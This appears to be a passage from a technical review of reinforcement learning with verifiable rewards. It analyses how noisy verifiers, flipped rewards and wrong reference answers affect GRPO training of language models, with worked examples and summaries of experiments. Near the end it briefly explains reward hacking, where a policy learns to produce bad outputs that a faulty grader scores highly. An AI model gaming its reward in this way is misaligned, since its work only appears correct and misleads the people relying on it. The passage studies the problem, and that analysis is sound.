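In the simplest version, the policy has one right option, one wrong option and a single logit that sets the odds between them. The average change in the logit is the advantage gap times $p(1-p)$, because both options have to turn up for the trainer to compare them. Converting a logit change into a probability change brings in $p(1-p)$ again. The result is

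$$\frac{dp}{dt} = -\eta \, \frac{J}{\sigma(p)} \, p^2 (1-p)^2$$

where $t$ counts training steps. Everything on the right except $J$ is positive, apart from the leading minus sign, so the sign of $J$ determines the direction of training. If $J$ is positive, $p$ falls towards 0. If $J$ is negative, $p$ rises towards 1 and the policy unlearns what it knew. If $J$ is exactly 0, the average update is zero, and only the luck of sampling moves the policy.

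Rad and colleagues summarise the case of positive $J$ as "rate, not fate": random errors slow training down without changing where it ends. They estimate that a verifier with $J = 0.5$ needs roughly twice as many steps as a perfect one. Their equation gives that figure only in the middle of training. With 20% false negatives and 30% false positives:

| Probability of a wrong answer | Advantage gap, perfect verifier | Advantage gap, noisy verifier | Speed relative to perfect verifier |
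|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 2.50 | 1.02 | 41% |
| 0.50 | 2.00 | 1.01 | 50% |
| 0.10 | 3.33 | 1.15 | 35% |
| 0.01 | 10.05 | 1.24 | 12% |

The slowdown near the end comes from false negatives. As long as the verifier never fails a right answer, dividing by the standard deviation magnifies the penalty on the rare wrong answer once the policy is almost always right. If the verifier fails a fifth of the right answers, the standard deviation never falls much below 0.4 and the magnification disappears. In the late stage of training, Rad and colleagues obtain

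$$p \approx \frac{\sqrt{\delta_N (1 - \delta_N)}}{\eta J} \cdot \frac{1}{t} \quad \text{with false negatives}, \qquad p \approx \frac{4}{\eta^2 J} \cdot \frac{1}{t^2} \quad \text{without}$$

Reaching 0.1% error therefore takes ten times as many steps as reaching 1% if there are false negatives, and about 3.2 times as many if there are none. False positives don't affect the exponent, because an almost perfect policy produces few wrong answers that the verifier could accept.

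The model also predicts that if a prompt has several types of correct solution, the type that is most likely at the start eventually takes all the probability, even though the verifier gives them the same reward. Policy gradient raises a correct output's logit in proportion to its current probability, so a method used in 60% of correct solutions gains more than one used in 40%, and its lead keeps growing. The probabilities of wrong answers even out, because the most likely one is pushed down the most. Random errors slow both processes but reverse them only if $J$ is negative, in which case a single type of wrong answer eventually dominates. These predictions describe average behavior, and in a real run a less common method could overtake a more common one through chance in sampling if the two start out close. Rad and colleagues also note that the natural gradient, which rescales each step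 to account for the shape of the probability distribution, would on average leave the shares of the correct types unchanged.

A KL penalty weakens the "rate, not fate" conclusion, because training then settles where the pull towards the reference model balances the reward. A smaller $J$ weakens the reward signal, so training settles closer to the reference model. With raw rewards, the best policy multiplies the reference model's odds of a right answer by $e^{J/\beta}$, where $\beta$ is the penalty weight. If the reference model is right 20% of the time and $\beta = 0.04$, accuracy still rises to almost 100% with $J = 0.5$, but with $J = 0.1$ it stops at 75% however long training lasts.

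### The Python experiment

Rad and colleagues tested their predictions by training Qwen-2.5-3B, a small open language model, to write Python programs. They treated the pass or fail result from each problem's unit tests as correct and flipped it at random at chosen rates. Training used 10,239 problems, groups of eight rollouts and no KL penalty, and ran for 1,410 steps, about two passes through the data. They ran each setting five times and measured the share of 594 held-out problems that the model solved on its first attempt. Before this training, the model solved about 12.8%.

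The last column below gives the average advantage gap in a group of eight as a fraction of the gap with a perfect verifier. It is a rough calculation from their setup and assumes that every prompt starts with a 12.8% pass rate. If the theory is right, this fraction should resemble the fraction of the clean improvement that each setting achieved.

| J | False negatives | False positives | Final accuracy | Change (points) | Fraction of clean improvement | Predicted fraction |
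|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 20.8% | +8.0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.7 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 18.6% | +5.8 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 0.3 | 0.70 | 0 | 16.0% | +3.2 | 0.40 | 0.33 |
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.70 | 14.6% | +1.8 | 0.23 | 0.27 |
| 0.0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 13.4% | +0.6 | 0.08 | 0 |
| −0.1 | 0.50 | 0.60 | 0.16% | −12.6 | −1.58 | −0.08 |

For $J \ge 0$, the fit is good for such a crude calculation, which even puts the two settings with $J = 0.3$ in the right order. When a model starts out mostly wrong, the verifier has many chances to produce false positives, which raise the standard deviation that GRPO divides by.

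The same difference is the opposite of what Rad and colleagues' formulas for the late stage of training predict, though they read it as support. According to the formulas, the setting without false negatives should have the faster $1/t^2$ decline, but it scored lower. The late-stage formulas probably don't apply to this experiment, since no model got past 21% accuracy.

The collapse at $J = -0.1$ is in the expected direction but far larger than expected. The average update should have been about a twelfth the size of the clean one, yet the model lost almost all its ability. Rad and colleagues suggest that a deteriorating model writes longer programs, which run into the length limit and score 0, and that these extra false negatives push $J$ further down. If so, the error rates did not stay constant, and the verifier went from slightly to very misleading during training.

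The experiment also can't show that noisy training eventually reaches the same performance as clean training. The models with $J = 0.3$ were still well behind when training stopped after two passes through the data, which is too few to tell whether they would have caught up. Rad and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

In a second programming experiment, training tolerated more verifier error. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) varied both error rates from 5% to 50% and recorded the best average test score in each run. Every setting with $J$ of at least 0.3 peaked between 0.860 and 0.906, and the lowest peak, 0.781, came at $J = 0$. Nearly every setting had only one run, and taking the best score from each run overstates how well the noisy ones did. According to the paper, its results don't show whether false positives or false negatives are worse in general.

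Verifier errors in practice aren't random, but experiments with them still give the theory some support. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained on programming problems whose existing unit tests passed some faulty programs but still separated right from wrong on average. Rad and colleagues' model predicts that wrong answers should not become more common under these conditions, and they didn't in any of the three families of runs. The model also predicts that the share of false positives should have declined, but in two of the three families it stayed flat, even after training continued for twice as long.

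### One false positive among eight wrong answers

The theory above uses exact averages, but a group of eight can be very far from average. If all eight answers are wrong, a perfect verifier would leave the policy unchanged. If the verifier passes one of them by mistake, that answer gets the advantage of +2.65 mentioned earlier, and the other seven get −0.38 each.

*Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) uses ±1 rewards, which give the same standardised advantages as 0/1 rewards, and writes the advantage of a rewarded answer as $\sqrt{n^-/n^+}$, where $n^+$ and $n^-$ count the rewarded and unrewarded answers in the group. GRPO therefore reinforces a rewarded answer more strongly when fewer answers in its group are rewarded, even if the reward is wrong. *Mitigating Think-Answer Mismatch in LLM Reasoning Through Noise-Aware Advantage Reweighting* (2025) adds that one wrong reward distorts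 the advantages of the whole group, because it changes the mean and standard deviation used to compute them.

Suppose the group for 17 × 6 contains seven copies of 92 and one of 112, and the false positive is given to 112. One step with a learning rate of 1 then raises the logit of 112 by 0.33 and lowers the logit of 92 by the same amount, which increases the probability of 112 from 30% to 43%.

The false positive is seven times as likely to land on one of the 92s, though, and then the logit of 112 falls by 0.047. One rise of 0.33 for every seven falls of 0.047 gives an average change of zero. The average change is also zero for any other group of wrong answers if each answer is equally likely to pass by mistake. The answers then all have the same expected advantage, which must be zero because the advantages in a group always sum to zero. False negatives in groups of right answers cancel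 in the same way.

Although the random updates average zero, later groups do not tend to undo the damage from earlier ones. After a lucky jump, 112 starts from its new, higher probability, and further false positives are as likely to push it up as down. Training recovers because of the signal from groups that contain both right and wrong answers. Over $n$ groups, that signal adds up in proportion to $n$, while the random displacement grows only like $\sqrt{n}$, so with enough groups the signal outweighs the displacement.

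The number of groups needed to average out the noise depends heavily on how often the policy is right. Sakib (2026), in *Luck Is Not Skill*, calculates that if a verifier fails right answers at random, an all-right group of eight gets mixed verdicts with probability 0.15 when the error rate is 2%, 0.34 at 5% and 0.57 at 10%. The same figures hold for false positives in all-wrong groups. If the policy gets a prompt right 1% of the time and the verifier passes 10% of wrong answers, about 53% of groups of eight contain only wrong answers and still produce an update, while fewer than 8% contain a right answer. If the verifier also makes no false negatives, the average advantage of a wrong answer in a large group is about −0.03, with random variation of about 1. A particular wrong answer would have to appear over a thousand times before that average could be distinguished from the noise.

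No ordinary training run visits one prompt that often. In Rad and colleagues' experiment, the policy generated about 16 answers to each problem in total. That is too few for the errors on any one problem to average out, so most of the averaging must have happened across problems, through the parameters they share. This should work well for general skills, such as handling empty inputs correctly, because thousands of problems involve them, but less well for a small dataset or a skill that few problems need.

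Group size also affects how accurate the advantages are. *MC-GRPO* (2026) found that with only two or four rollouts per prompt, the group average is so unreliable that answers often get an advantage of the wrong sign, even when the verifier makes no errors. *Your Group-Relative Advantage Is Biased* (2026) reports that larger groups bring the estimated advantages closer to the true ones but take more time and memory.

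Evidence conflicts on how much these spurious comparisons hurt in practice. In one programming experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, flipping every verdict in up to 15% of groups left the best validation score within 2 points of clean training. Flipping the verdicts of just 10% of individual rollouts lowered the score by 3.0 to 4.7 points. This fits the argument above, since flipping a whole group cannot create a difference between eight equally wrong answers.

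Sakib compared the two arrangements while training a small tool-using model with a grader that marked 10% of successful attempts as failures. The errors were either independent across rollouts or shared by all rollouts in a group. In separate measurements on saved models, sharing the errors cut the variance of the gradient by 21% to 30%. But it made no detectable difference to learning. The gap in average validation performance was 0.003, with a 95% interval from −0.029 to +0.033. With three runs per arrangement, a modest benefit could have gone undetected.

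### Committing to an answer too early

A policy that learns from its own samples can also settle on a bad answer before it has drawn enough samples for the errors to average out. *Understanding the Effect of Stochasticity in Policy Optimization* (Mei, Dai and colleagues, 2021) studies this in problems with a fixed set of actions. If a wrong action earns any positive reward, sampling it can make it more likely, so the policy samples it again, and the better actions become rarer and may stop appearing.

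Mei and colleagues measure the danger with a "committal rate". If the policy draws the same action every time and the combined probability of all other actions shrinks like $1/t^\alpha$, the committal rate for that action is $\alpha$. They prove that an algorithm is guaranteed to reach the best policy only if its committal rate for inferior actions is small.

A simple product shows why the exponent matters. Suppose the chance of trying anything else is $1/4$ on the next draw, then $1/9$, then $1/16$, and so on. The probability of never trying anything else is

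$$\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{9}\right)\left(1 - \tfrac{1}{16}\right) \cdots = \tfrac{1}{2}$$

so the policy has an even chance of being stuck for good. If the chances are $1/2$, $1/3$, $1/4$ and so on, the product is 0, and the policy is certain to try something else eventually. REINFORCE without a baseline is on the safe side of this line: repeatedly rewarding one action makes the rest shrink like $1/t$.

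Mei and colleagues conclude that an algorithm without outside information about which actions are best faces an unavoidable trade-off. It can either converge to the best policy with certainty, but no faster than $1/t$, or converge faster but sometimes fail. They also found that the best method can change when sampled gradients replace exact ones, so Rad and colleagues' $1/t^2$ result, which assumes exact averages, may not hold with sampled gradients.

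False positives make it easier for the policy to commit early to a wrong answer, though Mei and colleagues' argument holds without them. A few in a row can give a wrong answer a large lead, especially if the learning rate is high. When $J$ is positive, training still favours the right answer on average, as long as the policy keeps producing it. At a pass rate of 1 in 10,000, more than 99.9% of groups of eight contain no right answer. In those groups the expected update is zero, so the policy drifts at random and the rewards don't correct it.

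## Does it matter whether an error is redrawn each time or fixed to a task?

Errors that the grader redraws at every attempt can average out over repeated attempts at a task. A wrong reference answer stays the same across those attempts, so any correction has to come from other tasks.

### Random labels in image classification

Long before RLVR, there was evidence that supervised learning can work despite very many wrong labels. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) trained image classifiers on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, after adding up to 100 randomly labelled examples for every correctly labelled one. The best network still classified 91% of a clean test set correctly. On CIFAR-10, a harder set of small photographs, a larger network reached 85% with ten random labels per clean one.

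This works because the right label remains the most common. A hundred random labels spread over ten digits give each digit about ten, and the clean label brings the right digit to about eleven. A classifier that learned these frequencies exactly would give the right digit a probability of only 10.9% and each wrong digit 9.9%, but its answer would still be scored as correct because accuracy depends only on its top choice.

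Training with more random labels takes more data. To reach 90% accuracy, the network needed about 2,000 clean labels when each came with 10 random ones, and about 10,000 when each came with 50, so the total rose from about 22,000 training examples to 510,000. When Rolnick and colleagues simulated an infinitely large batch, in which the random labels cancel exactly, accuracy no longer fell as the noise increased. As with random reward errors, the noise shrank the average update without changing its direction.

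They then made one wrong label more common than the others. With 20 noisy labels per clean one, accuracy stayed close to its level under uniform noise until that wrong label was almost as common as the right one. Errors skewed towards easily confused digits did slightly less harm than errors skewed towards arbitrary ones.

In most of these experiments, the same image appeared many times with different labels, so the errors on each image could cancel. But accuracy was essentially the same when every noisy label went to a different image. A wrongly labelled image then had no correctly labelled copy, so the network must have averaged over similar images instead. Fixed errors can therefore cancel too, as long as the tasks are similar and their errors differ.

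The 2017 result doesn't carry over directly to language models. Its noise could depend on the digit but not on the particular image, whereas a wrong answer to a mathematics problem is often one that the particular problem makes likely. Policy-gradient training also uses labels differently. In classification every wrong label affects the loss, but in RLVR a wrong label is reinforced only if the model produces it, as Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Can LLMs Learn to Reason Robustly under Noisy Supervision?*

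### Youden's J for a single task

Suppose that a task's reference answer is wrong, and call it $w$. The verifier fails every right answer, so its true-positive rate on this task is 0. It passes a wrong answer only if that answer is $w$, so its false-positive rate is the share of the policy's wrong answers that equal $w$. If $p$ is the probability of a right answer, then

$$J_{\text{task}} = 0 - q = -q, \qquad q = \frac{\pi_\theta(w \mid x)}{1 - p}$$

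This can be zero or negative but never positive. In the 17 × 6 example, where the policy answers 102 (right) 20% of the time, 92 half the time and 112 the rest, four possible reference answers give these average updates:

| Reference answer | J for the task | Change in logit of 102 | Of 92 | Of 112 | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 102 | 1 | +0.16 | −0.10 | −0.06 | 100% |
| 92 | −0.625 | −0.10 | +0.25 | −0.15 | 30% |
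| 112 | −0.375 | −0.06 | −0.15 | +0.21 | 50% |
| 999 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 80% |

If the model never produces the wrong reference answer, all rewards are zero and the model learns nothing from the task. If it does, training rewards that answer and penalises the right one. The right answer's logit changes by exactly $J$ times what it would under a correct reference. $J$ also gets worse during training, because $q$ rises towards 1 as 92 replaces the other wrong answers.

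With 999 as the reference, most verdicts are correct but $J$ is 0, as with the earlier verifier that failed every answer. Gupta and Joshi describe a real case in which the label is the model's most common answer. At the start of training, only 37% of the labels were correct, but 92% of the rewards were correct because wrong answers rarely matched a wrong label.

Now suppose the reference is redrawn on each visit, and is 102 on 60% of visits and 92 on the other 40%. The average $J$ is $0.6 \times 1 - 0.4 \times 0.625 = 0.35$, and the logit of 102 rises by 0.056 in the average update. The logit of 92 also rises at first, by 0.04, because the average reward for 92 is higher than the policy's current average. But 102 has the highest average reward, so the policy eventually settles on it, as in the earlier 60/40 example.

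If the misprint instead permanently affects 40% of a large set of such tasks, the average $J$ across the set is still 0.35. But a policy that learned each task separately would end up right on 60% of the tasks and wrong on 40%, and more training would make it more confident in both its right and wrong answers.

A neural network shares parameters between tasks, so its behaviour falls somewhere between these two cases. Yang and colleagues derive a threshold for the share of wrong labels below which right answers should still gain ground on the mislabelled problems:

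$$\rho_c = \frac{\gamma G_c}{\gamma G_c + G_n}$$

Here $G_c$ and $G_n$ are the average sizes of the advantages on clean and mislabelled problems, and $\gamma$ measures how much a step towards the right answer on a clean problem also helps on a mislabelled one. If $G_c = G_n$, the threshold is 50% when $\gamma$ is 1 and 20% when $\gamma$ is 0.25. The derivation assumes that the right answer starts out more likely than the wrong label, which is often false on hard problems.

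Both effects appeared in their training runs. With half the labels wrong, the accuracy of the model's most common answer rose at a similar rate on clean and mislabelled problems early in training. Later, it kept rising on the clean problems but fell behind on the mislabelled ones.

### Flipped rewards that did little harm

Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, trained Qwen-2.5-7B, an open language model, on 57,000 mathematics problems with correct reference answers. To add errors, they set a probability that all of a problem's rollouts would have their rewards reversed, so that wrong answers earned 1 and right answers earned 0.

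The model initially scored about 5% on MATH-500, a test of 500 math problems. Training with correct rewards raised its score to a peak of 75.85%. With 40% of problems flipped, the peak was 72.02%, and the model improved almost as fast. At 50%, training "collapsed", but Gupta and Joshi point out that this was a failure to learn, as expected when $J$ is 0.

Llama-3.1-8B, a model from a different developer, collapsed more severely. Its accuracy fell to 0 at a flip rate of 30%, where $J$ is 0.4 and the theory predicts only slower learning.

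Lv and colleagues flipped the rewards for whole problems because they expected errors on individual rollouts to slow training without much affecting the final result. In the programming experiment described earlier, however, individual flips did more damage than flips of whole groups. The two experiments used different baselines, though. Lv and colleagues used PPO, with a second network's prediction of the reward as the baseline, so training can still reinforce four wrong answers that all earn 1, which GRPO cannot do.

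The experiment also provides little evidence about whether errors on one problem average out over repeated visits. At 128 problems per step, the 150 steps shown cover about 19,000 problems, a third of the pool, so few if any came up twice. Redrawing a flip at each visit would therefore have been almost the same as fixing it to the problem. As in Rad and colleagues' experiment, most of the averaging must have been across problems.

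The gain from 5% to 72% also overstates how much the model learned from the verdicts. In another run, Lv and colleagues ignored correctness and rewarded phrases such as "first I need to", and the model still peaked at 70.21%. Training with correct rewards peaked 5.6 points higher than that, and training with 40% of rewards flipped peaked 1.8 points higher, about a third as much. By this measure, the noise removed most of the benefit of checking answers, roughly as expected with a $J$ of 0.2.

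### Wrong reference answers that did more harm

Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, object that flipped rewards are unrealistic, since most mathematics verifiers are fixed programs and the common problem is a wrong reference answer. They also found a flaw in a 2025 result from Shao and colleagues, who reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5 points of clean training on MATH-500. When Zhu and Kang checked 20 of those "wrong" answers by hand, 8 were right. Either the problem had several correct answers and the original reference gave only one, or the checking program had failed to recognise an equivalent expression.

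To clean the dataset, they used one language model to list every correct answer to each problem and another to compare the supposedly wrong answers with that list. This removed 16.4% of the data and left 12,769 problems. Finally, they checked 100 of the second model's judgements by hand and found no errors.

They trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a version of Qwen with extra mathematical pretraining, with GRPO and 16 rollouts per problem. The main runs made three passes through the data, so the model met the same wrong answer each time. They compared four sources of reward:

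- Correct reference answers gave the best results.
- Wrong answers that the same base model had generated left it 9.0 points lower on MATH-500, 10.0 lower on AIME and 8.5 lower on AMC (two mathematics competitions).
- A reward for putting any answer in the requested box did as well as the model's own wrong answers, or up to 5.6 points better.
- Random whole numbers, such as one between 1 and 1,000, left the model 6.7 to 27.8 points below where it had started.

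Zhu and Kang call both the second and the fourth result "collapse", but the two results are very different. The model trained on its own wrong answers still beat the untrained model when each had one attempt per problem. With several attempts, it scored up to 6.1 points lower than the untrained model, so it had become more consistent but lost the ability to solve some problems. The model trained on random numbers lost ability outright, and Zhu and Kang stopped that run after two passes.

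Training on the model's own mistakes could also look successful. The average training reward was 149% higher than with correct answers, because the model already tended to give the answers being rewarded. Its responses became shorter and less varied.

### Why were random wrong answers worse?

The result for random-number labels is surprising because a model should rarely give the same number as its answer. Nearly all the rewards should therefore be zero, making the data useless but not harmful. Labels taken from the model's own mistakes should be more harmful.

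A possible explanation is that the model sometimes matched the random labels by chance. Any whole-number answer in the range matches a random label about once in 1,000 tries, and each training step used 1,024 rollouts, so there would have been about one match per step. In a group of 16, a single success gets an advantage of +3.87, and almost every other group contributes nothing. If the optimiser rescales small gradients, as Adam does, that one lucky guess could determine most of a full-sized update. Zhu and Kang don't test this, but their runs had no KL penalty to limit how far the model drifted from its starting point.

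Yang and colleagues made a cleaner comparison. They trained Qwen3-4B-Base on 800 problems and replaced a share of the labels in one of two ways: with strings that the model was very unlikely to write, or with wrong answers from its own current rollouts. The scores are averages over six mathematics tests, on which the untrained model scored 24.8:

| Share of wrong labels | Answers the model almost never gives | Answers the model gives |
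|---|---|---|
| 10% | 44.5 | 38.2 |
| 30% | 38.7 | 37.0 |
| 50% | 36.1 | 35.5 |
| 70% | 36.8 | 35.0 |
| 90% | 36.2 | 21.7 |

Unreachable labels never brought the model below its starting point, even at 90% noise, but reachable labels did. At intermediate noise levels the two columns are close, and the left one doesn't fall steadily, so small differences are weak evidence. With 4,000 problems and half the labels wrong, the scores rose to 40.5 and 37.8. As in the MNIST experiments, more clean examples helped even though the proportion of noise stayed the same.

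Redrawing the labels did not prevent the poor results in the right-hand column. Yang and colleagues used a new wrong answer from the model as the label at each visit, but the right answer to those problems never earned a reward, so averaging over repeated visits could not favour it.

The collapse between 70% and 90% fits a rough calculation. If a share $f$ of the tasks have wrong references, the average $J$ across tasks is $(1 - f) - fq$, which stays positive as long as

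$$f < \frac{1}{1 + q}$$

When $q = 0$, as with unreachable labels, some signal remains until every label is wrong. Turning points at 70% and 90% wrong labels correspond to $q = 0.43$ and $q = 0.11$ respectively, where $q$ is the fraction of the model's wrong answers that match the label. That range seems plausible, although $q$ changes during training and GRPO doesn't weight every task equally.

### How much of the disagreement is real?

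The two sides report similar drops in accuracy at similar levels of noise. Lv and colleagues' model scored 3.8 points lower on MATH-500 when rewards were flipped on 40% of problems. With half the labels wrong, Zhu and Kang's models scored at least 3 points lower on the same test than with clean training. The models and scoring rules differ, so the comparison is imprecise, but the results don't seem to contradict each other. Lv and colleagues call the loss small relative to a gain of about 70 points, while Zhu and Kang call it serious relative to training with perfect labels.

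Most of the difference in the headline figures comes from the share of clean data. Zhu and Kang's losses of 8 to 10 points come from training with no correct labels, whereas Lv and colleagues never flipped more than half. As Zhu and Kang raised the share of wrong labels from 10% to 100%, the average loss rose steadily from 1.5 to 9.8 points.

Gupta and Joshi instead attribute the conflict to the kind of error, which was random flips in one case and labels that follow the model's own mistakes in the other. The kind of error does matter, but at the same error rate, flips should do more harm. A flipped problem rewards every wrong answer, so its $J$ is −1, while a wrong reference rewards only one wrong answer, so its $J$ is $-q$. This explains why learning stopped at 50% flips but continued with 50% wrong references. Neither experiment tested this, but over many passes wrong references could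 become more harmful than flips, because redrawn flips would cancel out on each problem and fixed references would not.

The flawed dataset explains less, since it has no bearing on Lv and colleagues, who started from correct references. Even for Shao and colleagues' result, the contamination may be only part of the explanation. If the loss grows roughly in proportion to the share of wrong labels, 16.4% correct labels would account for about 1.5 points, but the two results differ by about 4. Differences in training or chance could explain the rest. MATH-500 is also a questionable test for these models, since *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) argues that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had already seen its problems.

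Zhu and Kang's strongest evidence about ordinary data comes from a different task, turning English questions into database queries. They took 600 examples from BIRD, a widely used training set, and corrected 372 of them. Five models trained on the corrected examples scored 5.7 to 12.1 points higher than the same models trained on the originals. Human annotators had made the original mistakes, and the models were trained on each one ten times. These mistakes lowered scores about as much as entirely wrong labels did in mathematics, even though 38% of the queries needed no correction. Annotators may misread similar questions in similar ways, in which case their errors would not cancel across tasks.

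### Models that learn the wrong answers faster

The same wrong labels can affect models very differently. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, replaced correct labels with the model's most frequent wrong answer. Qwen models still improved on new mathematics and science problems. But once half or more of the labels were wrong, Llama did clearly worse on mathematics, as did Qwen on unfamiliar graph puzzles. *Mirage or Method?* (2025) similarly found that models tolerate bad rewards mainly on tasks that already suit them.

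Rahman and colleagues argue that some models fail with noisy labels because they memorise individual answers before they learn anything general. When trained on just eight correctly labelled problems, Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct came within 1% of its highest training reward after 55 steps, while Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B took 302 steps and improved far more on new problems. Llama's training reward also rose similarly whether its labels were right or wrong, as one would expect if it was memorising the answers. However, after further pretraining on mathematics and fine-tuning on worked reasoning, a Llama model that had failed with noisy labels could generalise from them.

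## Which wrongly scored outputs gain probability?

The effect of a wrong score also depends on which output receives it. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) found that misjudging a single output can hinder the growth of the oracle reward, barely affect it, or speed it up. The result depends on the size of the error and on how likely the policy is to produce each output at the start of training.

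### The pull of similar outputs

Their theory considers one prompt with a finite list of possible outputs. Each output $y$ has a fixed feature vector $\phi(y)$, a list of numbers that describes it, and its logit is the inner product of that vector with the policy's parameters. This is a linear softmax policy. The trainer follows the exact average gradient in very small steps. The logit of $y$ then changes at the rate

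$$\frac{dz_y}{dt} = \pi(y)\,A(y)\,\|\phi(y)\|^2 + \sum_{y' \neq y} \pi(y')\,A(y')\,\langle \phi(y'), \phi(y) \rangle$$

where $A(y)$ is the output's advantage. The first term is the familiar product of probability and advantage, scaled by the length of the feature vector. The second is the pull of the other outputs. An output whose features resemble those of a high-scoring output rises along with it, and one with opposed features falls. If all the feature vectors are at right angles and have length 1, the pull disappears and only probability times advantage remains.

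Take three unrelated outputs, one bad, one mediocre and one best:

| Output | Initial probability | Oracle reward | Change in logit | Change if the grader scores the mediocre output 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 0.50 | 0 | −0.138 | −0.025 |
| Mediocre | 0.45 | 0.5 | +0.101 | −0.023 |
| Best | 0.05 | 1 | +0.036 | +0.048 |

With correct scores, the policy's average reward is 0.275, so the best output has an advantage of 0.725 and the mediocre one has an advantage of 0.225. But the policy produces the mediocre output nine times as often, so that output's logit grows about 2.8 times as fast as the best output's. If the grader wrongly scores the mediocre output 0, the average falls to 0.05 and only the best output's logit grows.

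This difference persists through training. With correct scores and a learning rate of 1, repeated exact updates raise the mediocre output's probability to 84% by about step 20, and the best output takes about 55 steps to reach 90%. When the mediocre output is scored 0 instead, the best output reaches 90% in about 25 steps, even though the grader is wrong on 45% of rollouts at the start of that run.

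### Errors that usually do no harm

Shang and colleagues describe two kinds of error that have little effect on training. One is a wrong score still below the policy's initial average. Exact gradient steps never lower the average score, so an output that starts below the average stays below it, and its own contribution to its logit is always negative. In the example, scoring the bad output 0.2 instead of 0 raises the average to 0.375, but the bad output still loses probability.

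There are two exceptions. If the best output wrongly gets a low score, training makes it less likely. An output that scores below average can also gain probability when training reinforces similar outputs that score high.

Even without these exceptions, "harmless" is slightly too strong, because one output's score changes the average that all the other scores are compared with. If the grader scores the bad output −1, the average drops to −0.225, and the mediocre output's logit grows 5.3 times as fast as the best one's, up from 2.8 times. The bad output loses probability faster, but more of what it loses goes to the mediocre output.

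The other harmless kind is a wrong score for an output that the policy rarely produces. Such an output has little effect even when the trainer computes the exact gradient over every possible output, because the softmax multiplies its contribution by its own probability. Shang and colleagues prove this in their Proposition 2. If the grader is wrong by at most $\Delta$, and only on a set of outputs whose total initial probability is at most

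$$\frac{2\,\epsilon}{\Delta\, e^{10 B^2 T}}$$

then up to training time $T$ the policy stays within $\epsilon$ of the one that correct scores would have produced. Here $B$ is the length of the longest feature vector, and the distance is total variation, the largest difference in probability that the two policies give to any set of outputs.

The guarantee weakens quickly with time. With $B = 1$, $\Delta = 1$ and a tolerance of 1%, it requires the wrongly scored outputs to have a total probability of at most about one in a million at $T = 1$, which corresponds to one step at a learning rate of 1. At $T = 2$ the limit is about 4 in 100 billion. The real effect of rare errors is probably far smaller than this worst case, but the proposition doesn't show that they stay harmless over a long run. An output with the highest score keeps gaining probability relative to the others, even if slowly, and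 could eventually dominate.

### Stalling on a mediocre output

Giving a low score to a mediocre output can speed up training, as in the example. In their main theorem, Shang and colleagues prove that the time saved grows without limit as the best output's initial probability approaches zero. They compare two training runs that start from the same policy, one with the oracle reward and one with the same reward except that the mediocre output gets the lowest score. Each run ends when its average oracle reward is so close to the maximum that settling on the mediocre output would not be enough.

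This happens because the mediocre output gains probability so quickly that the best output becomes even rarer. Once nearly every rollout is mediocre, the average reward nearly equals the mediocre reward. The mediocre output then has an advantage close to zero, and the best output has a large advantage but almost no probability, so both logits hardly move. In the example, if the best output starts at 0.5% and the mediocre one at 49.5%, the best output takes more than 3,000 steps to reach 90% with correct scores, but about 150 if the mediocre output is scored 0.

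The theorem makes strong assumptions about rewards and starting probabilities, besides exact gradients and unrelated outputs:

- There is one best output and one mediocre output with a positive reward. All the others share a single reward of zero or less.
- The bad outputs have a combined initial probability of less than 10%, so the policy starts out giving the mediocre output at least 88%.
- The best output starts out very rare. With rewards of 1, 0.8 and −1, its probability has to be below about one in a million.

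The proof therefore covers a policy that already strongly prefers the mediocre output. If $p_0$ is the best output's initial probability, the run with the oracle reward takes time at least on the order of $p_0^{-14/13}$, and the other run takes at most on the order of $p_0^{-1}$. As $p_0$ shrinks, the difference grows without limit, but the ratio grows very slowly. Making the best output a million times rarer multiplies the guaranteed ratio by only about 2.9. The example suggests that the real effect can be much stronger, because a tenfold drop in the initial probability raised the ratio there from about 2 to more than 20.

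Controlled experiments also show stalling well outside the theorem's assumptions. Shang and colleagues trained small policies with five possible outputs: a best one with reward 1, a mediocre one with reward 0.8, and three with reward −1. The mediocre output started at 50% probability and the best one at 5%, 10% or 15%. With correct scores, the policy first concentrated on the mediocre output and stalled there, and the stall lasted longer when the best output started at a lower probability. When the mediocre output was scored −1 instead, the policy moved directly to the best one. REINFORCE showed similar trends with sampled gradients.

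Scoring a mediocre output too low can help or harm training, depending on how similar its features are to those of the best output. If the features are opposed, each step towards the mediocre output pushes the best one down, and Shang and colleagues prove that the policy may never reach the best one. If the features are similar, steps towards the mediocre output can also push the best one up. For example, if the feature vectors of the two outputs in the example have an inner product of 0.5, the best one's logit initially grows by 0.087 per step with correct scores but by only 0.036 if the mediocre output is scored 0. If the features are very similar and the best output's vector is longer, a low score for the mediocre output can keep the policy from ever favouring the best one.

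This matters for language models because a nearly correct solution often shares most of its steps with a correct one. Penalizing the nearly correct solution may help if the model needs a different approach, but it is less likely to help if the model only needs to finish the same one.

### High and middling scores for bad outputs

The most familiar harmful error is scoring a bad output above the best one. A policy that maximises the score then produces the bad output, which researchers call reward hacking.

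A verifier that returns only 0 or 1 can't score a wrong answer above a right one, but training can still favor the wrong answer when the two tie. If the bad output in the example scores 1, it has the same advantage as the best output and ten times the probability, so its logit grows ten times as fast. The gap in probability between them therefore keeps widening, as it does between more and less common types of correct solution in Rad and colleagues' model.

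Training slows when a bad output gets a middling score. This is the stalling problem with the roles reversed, since the grader now gives 0.5 to an output worth 0. In the example, this mistake lengthens training from about 25 steps to about 55. The policy still reaches the best output eventually, but if training stopped at step 25, the model would give the worthless output 83% of the time.

An output can have a middling average score even when the verifier returns only 0 or 1. A program with a timing bug that passes its unit tests on half of all runs has an average reward of 0.5. If the policy rarely solves the problem properly, 0.5 can be well above the policy's average reward.

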